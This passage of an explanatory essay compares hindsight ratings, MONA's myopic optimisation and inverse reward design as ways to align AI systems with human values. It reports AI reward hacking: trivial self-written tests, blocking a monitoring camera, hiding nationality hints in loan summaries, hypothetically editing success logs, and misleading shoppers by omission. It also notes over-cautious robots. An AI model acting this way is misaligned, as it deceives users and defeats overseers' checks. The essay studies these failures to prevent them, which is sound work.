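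A rater with hindsight can also miss a mistake if they don't see the alternatives. A shopper wanted a dishwasher with adjustable racks. Two models had them, at $950 and $770, but the chatbot trained with hindsight mentioned only the $950 one. He bought it, for a utility of 770/950, or about 0.81. Learning that its racks were adjustable gave him no reason to complain. Liang and colleagues also tried a version that reveals everything about all three products, which should expose such omissions, though real shoppers rarely learn that much.

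### A second rating, days later

Real outcomes would be better evidence than simulated ones. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a browser extension that requests two ratings of a chatbot conversation on a subject such as travel or shopping. It requests the first right after the conversation and the second when the user opens an email that seems related, such as a booking confirmation.

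Eight people used the extension for two weeks and rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart. They changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer in 40 cases, lowering it in 32. One participant had confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy the chatbot had described, then learned from one of them that it was no longer in force. Another raised his ratings of an answer about a school project after reading several papers on the subject.

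The evidence for a general fall in trust is weak. Of the five qualities that Gebreegziabher and colleagues report, only trust showed a statistically significant change (p = 0.045). If nothing had changed, five independent tests would still have a 23 percent chance of producing at least one result below 0.05. The researchers also can't tell whether the second ratings reflected better judgment or hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was obvious all along. They haven't trained a model on such ratings, so it isn't known whether doing so would improve its advice.

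### How far ahead should a system look?

Developers also have to decide how much a late consequence should count. A system trained by reinforcement learning usually maximises a sum of rewards in which each step of delay multiplies a reward by a discount factor, γ:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Suppose an action brings +1 now and −5 after 20 steps. Its total value is 1 − 5γ²⁰.

| Discount factor | Weight of the later loss | Value of the action |
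|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.12 | +0.39 |
| 0.99 | 0.82 | −3.09 |

The system will take the action if γ is below about 0.92. Better forecasts won't help, because it may already predict the loss perfectly. Its discounting is exponential, so its preference, unlike many people's, won't change as the loss gets closer, but it will still cause the harm.

A higher discount factor, γ, makes rating harder because raters have to see further ahead. Liang and colleagues show that if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and raters see N steps of consequences, what they haven't seen can change the comparison between two assistants by at most γᴺ⁺¹/(1 − γ). To bring this limit below 1, the maximum reward for a single step, raters need to see 21 steps if γ is 0.9 and 458 steps if it is 0.99.

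Looking further ahead also lets a system learn plans that its designers never intended. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated agent that earns 1 for each box it pushes into a hole and loses 0.01 for each step it takes. The designers want it to push in one box. A camera monitors the hole and ends the task when it detects a box going in, but the agent can block the camera's view with one box and then push in both. If the intended plan takes 10 steps and the camera-blocking plan takes 30, they earn 0.9 and 1.7, so an agent that counts all its future rewards will block the camera.

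### Leaving the foresight to people

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind respond with a method called myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval (MONA), which sets the discount factor to 0. The system learns to choose the action with the highest sum of immediate reward and an approval score. A human or automated overseer sets this score by estimating how useful the action will be later. The system can still learn to take actions whose benefits come later, but only when the overseer can see why they might help.

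In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then a program to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write test cases that all had the same right answer, which made it easy to write a program that passed. For example, if the task is to recognise prime numbers and every test uses a prime, a program that always answers "yes" will pass. The model trained with MONA scored lower on its own tests, but its programs did better on good hidden tests. Both models received the same rewards at each step, and the only difference was that ordinary training also credited the first step with the reward from the second.

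In another test, a model had to summarise a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the summary. The researchers made up the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70 percent of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to hint at nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more harshly when the applicant was English than when she was Welsh. The model trained with MONA didn't do this, and performed about as well as it could without knowing the nationality.

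This works only if approval comes from a forecast. When Farquhar and colleagues instead based approval of a summary on the decision a fixed copy of the model later made, the hints came back.

MONA also prevents a system from learning good plans that nobody understands. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that looked like a blunder to experts at the time. An overseer would probably have given that move a low score. Farquhar and colleagues therefore didn't recommend MONA for the systems of early 2025, when they thought developers could still detect and correct most cheating.

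### Forecasts or outcomes?

Liang and colleagues distrust people's forecasts because a chatbot can influence them, while Farquhar and colleagues distrust training on outcomes because a system may get good measured results in a way nobody wanted. Farquhar and colleagues' method, MONA, wouldn't have helped the man who bought the wrong television, because the chatbot misled him in a single step that looked good to him. They accept this, and would deal with such cases by helping raters check answers. Hindsight wouldn't have helped with the loans, because the decisions that used nationality had better measured outcomes.

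Each experiment suits the method it was meant to support. The shopping chatbot can't alter the table that determines whether its advice was good, and the loan data reward prejudice by design. To choose a method for a real task, the developer needs to know whether the system can affect how its results look. A shopping chatbot can't change whether a television is 8K, so hindsight seems the better choice. An agent that works for days on a company's computers might be able to edit the logs that record its success. Foresight seems safer in that case, even if it rules out some good plans.

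Personal advice is more difficult. A chatbot that persuades a man to leave his job may keep talking to him for months and persuade him that leaving was a success, even if it wasn't. Training on his later rating would then reward the chatbot for both the bad advice and the reassurance. Simulated hindsight avoids this by leaving the conversation out of the simulation.

Developers could also look for better forecasters. Farquhar and colleagues suggest commissioning research teams or opening prediction markets, where people bet on how a plan will turn out. But they warn that a trader who noticed the hidden hints in a loan summary could bet that the loan would do well. The overseer would see a confident forecast and unknowingly reward the cheating.

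### Two men who drink

Instead of using ratings, a system could infer what people value from what they do. The simplest method assumes that people usually choose what is best for them and make only random mistakes. Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2015), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, point out that this method goes wrong for someone who smokes every day while wishing he could quit. It would predict his behaviour well but wrongly infer that he values smoking.

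Locke's drinker presents the same problem. Suppose one man is the hyperbolic discounter from the earlier example, who gives the sickness only half its weight at the table. The other doesn't discount and gets the same sickness, but he loves wine, and it is worth 18 to him. At the table, drinking looks worth +2 to both men. Evans and colleagues assume that people choose an option with probability proportional to e^(αU), where U is how good the option looks and α is how reliably they pick the one that looks better. If α is 1, both men drink on 88 percent of evenings.

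A system that buys groceries for the discounter or the wine lover has to tell which man it is serving, because an evening's wine leaves the discounter 6 worse off and the wine lover 2 better off. To do that, it would need data on their choices in other circumstances.

| Circumstances | How drinking looks to the discounter | How it looks to the wine lover |
|---|---|---|
| At the table, with the sickness eight hours later | 10 − 8 = +2 | 18 − 16 = +2 |
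| At the table, with the sickness at once | 10 − 16 = −6 | 18 − 16 = +2 |
| Deciding a day in advance | 2.5 − 3.2 = −0.7 | 18 − 16 = +2 |

When Locke claims that nobody would drink if the sickness came with the last sip, he is in effect guessing that all drinkers are like the first man.

Evans and colleagues wrote a program that makes such comparisons. From a person's actions, it calculates the probability of many possible combinations of values, beliefs, discounting and random error. In one example, a woman walking towards a vegetarian café by the shortest route goes into a doughnut shop on the way. She may have wanted to eat at the café and failed to foresee the temptation. Another woman takes a longer route to the café, perhaps because she knows she would give in if she passed the doughnut shop. Or she may have set out for a noodle shop without knowing that it was closed.

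Given an imaginary woman who chose doughnuts twice and the café once, the program still assigned a probability of 0.59 to her preferring the café. A program without discounting inferred that she preferred doughnuts. Of 50 people shown the same three choices, 54 percent said she preferred the café, which is too close to half to show that most people would agree with the program. Even if most people did agree, that would not show that the program was right, because nobody knows what the woman really values.

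The program can also recognise only biases its designers have described. *Designing Fiduciary Artificial Intelligence* (2023) notes that anyone who infers values from behaviour has to assume a discount rate or estimate it from the same behaviour. It also suggests that an AI adviser could benefit people by helping them correct inconsistent choices, but the adviser would first have to know which choices were mistakes.

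### Why behaviour alone isn't enough

An observer can use the table to tell the two men apart only if he already counts discounting as a mistake. A third man might make the same choices as the discounter because he believes that a pain matters less the later it comes. He would say that he has made no mistake, and his choices about wine could not prove him wrong.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person by a reward function R, which represents his values, and a planner p, which turns those values into behaviour and includes all his biases. They prove that an observer who sees only the behaviour, p(R), can explain it by any values if he chooses the planner to match. For example, a man who drinks wine every night might love wine and do what he wants, or he might hate it and always do the opposite of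 what he wants.

The second explanation sounds absurd, and scientists usually reject absurd explanations in favour of simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. By this measure the absurd explanation is about as simple as the sensible one, because a programmer can turn one into the other by reversing the sign of the man's values and making him pursue the opposite of what he values.

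Choosing the simplest explanation can even mean choosing an empty one. Any explanation that fits a man's behaviour must contain enough information to reproduce it. "He values doing exactly what he does, and does whatever he values" needs almost no information beyond that, while a sensible explanation needs much more, such as how strongly nearness distorts each of his choices. The simplest explanation therefore treats him as perfectly rational, just as defining a person's good by his choices does. Armstrong and Mindermann can't prove that every sensible explanation is more complicated, because they have no definition of "sensible" and their measure of complexity depends partly on the programming language. But the point about reversed signs shows that simplicity won't identify a person's values.

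They conclude that a system needs normative assumptions about what counts as a mistake and which values are more likely. People must share many of these assumptions, because they often agree about what someone wants and when that person is being irrational. For example, most people would take the smoker's wish to quit more seriously than his next cigarette. Even if the system asks the smoker directly, his answer is one more piece of behaviour, and the system has to assume that he is sincere and knows what is good for him.

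### Treating an objective as evidence

Designers can also make mistakes when they write down a system's objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) describes a hypothetical engineer, Alice, who builds a robot to fetch gold. She rewards it for arriving quickly and for keeping off the grass. She doesn't think of lava, so she leaves it out of the objective, and a robot that follows the objective literally will drive straight through any lava in its way.

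The method treats the objective as evidence of what Alice wants. The robot assumes that she probably wrote an objective that works well in the places she had in mind. Those places had no lava, so she would have written the same objective whether or not she minded lava. The robot therefore can't infer from the objective whether she minds lava, and it shouldn't treat the omission as permission to enter it.

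Suppose the gold is worth 10 and each step subtracts 1. The route through the lava takes 4 steps and the route around it takes 8, so they appear to be worth 6 and 2. If there is even a 5 percent chance that lava would cause Alice a loss of 100, the short route is worth only 6 − 5 = 1 on average, and the robot should go around. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, robots using this method did substantially better than robots that took the objective literally.

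The method can make a robot too cautious. If Alice also forgot to mention wooden bridges, the robot may avoid a good one. How cautious it is depends on how its designers handle the uncertainty. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) lists several options, such as choosing the plan with the best worst case, however unlikely that case is. More evidence would reduce the uncertainty. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) proposes that designers write a separate objective for each of several environments, and that the robot combine them. If one of those environments has a bridge, the robot can learn that Alice doesn't mind bridges.

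### When is it worth asking?

A robot that is unsure what Alice wants could also ask her. If it thinks there is an even chance that lava matters, it will go around and get 2. If it asks first, it will get 6 half the time and 2 the other half, an average of 4. Asking is therefore worthwhile as long as it lowers that average by less than 2.

Hadfield-Menell and others had turned this idea into a general model in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). In this model, now called an assistance game, a person and a machine share one objective, but only the person knows what it is. The machine does best by watching the person, asking questions, and accepting correction. In *AssistanceZero* (2025), Cassidy Laidlaw and colleagues trained an assistant this way to help people construct buildings in the computer game Minecraft, and the people who used it needed fewer actions to finish. The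 result is encouraging because earlier work had used much simpler settings. But people building a house in Minecraft know what they want it to look like, so the result doesn't show whether the method works when people are unsure what they want.

One objection is that a machine stops asking once it is sure, even if it is wrong. Suppose a shopping assistant for the two drinkers puts the chance that its user is the wine lover at 80 percent. Ordering wine is then worth 0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 6 = 0.4 on average. With a truthful answer about which man he is, it would order only for the wine lover and average 0.8 × 2 = 1.6, so the answer is worth 1.2. At 99 percent, the answer is worth only 0.06, too little to justify bothering him, so the assistant won't ask. If it reached 99 percent by assuming that frequent wine buyers must be better off with wine, it will keep ordering wine for the discounter. Armstrong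 and Mindermann cite earlier work showing that a wrong model of what people value can lead a machine to make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

Also, asking helps only if the person gives the right answer. At eight in the evening both men will say yes to wine, because it looks worth +2 to them, and the assistant will learn nothing. If it asks a day earlier, the discounter will say no. So an assistant that serves people like him should ask in advance and keep to the answer, much as his wife might lock up his money at his request.

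This wouldn't work for the drinker who discounts exponentially, since he would say yes on both days. Whether the assistant should order his wine depends on whether a pain really matters less because it comes later, and he and the assistant's designers may disagree about that.
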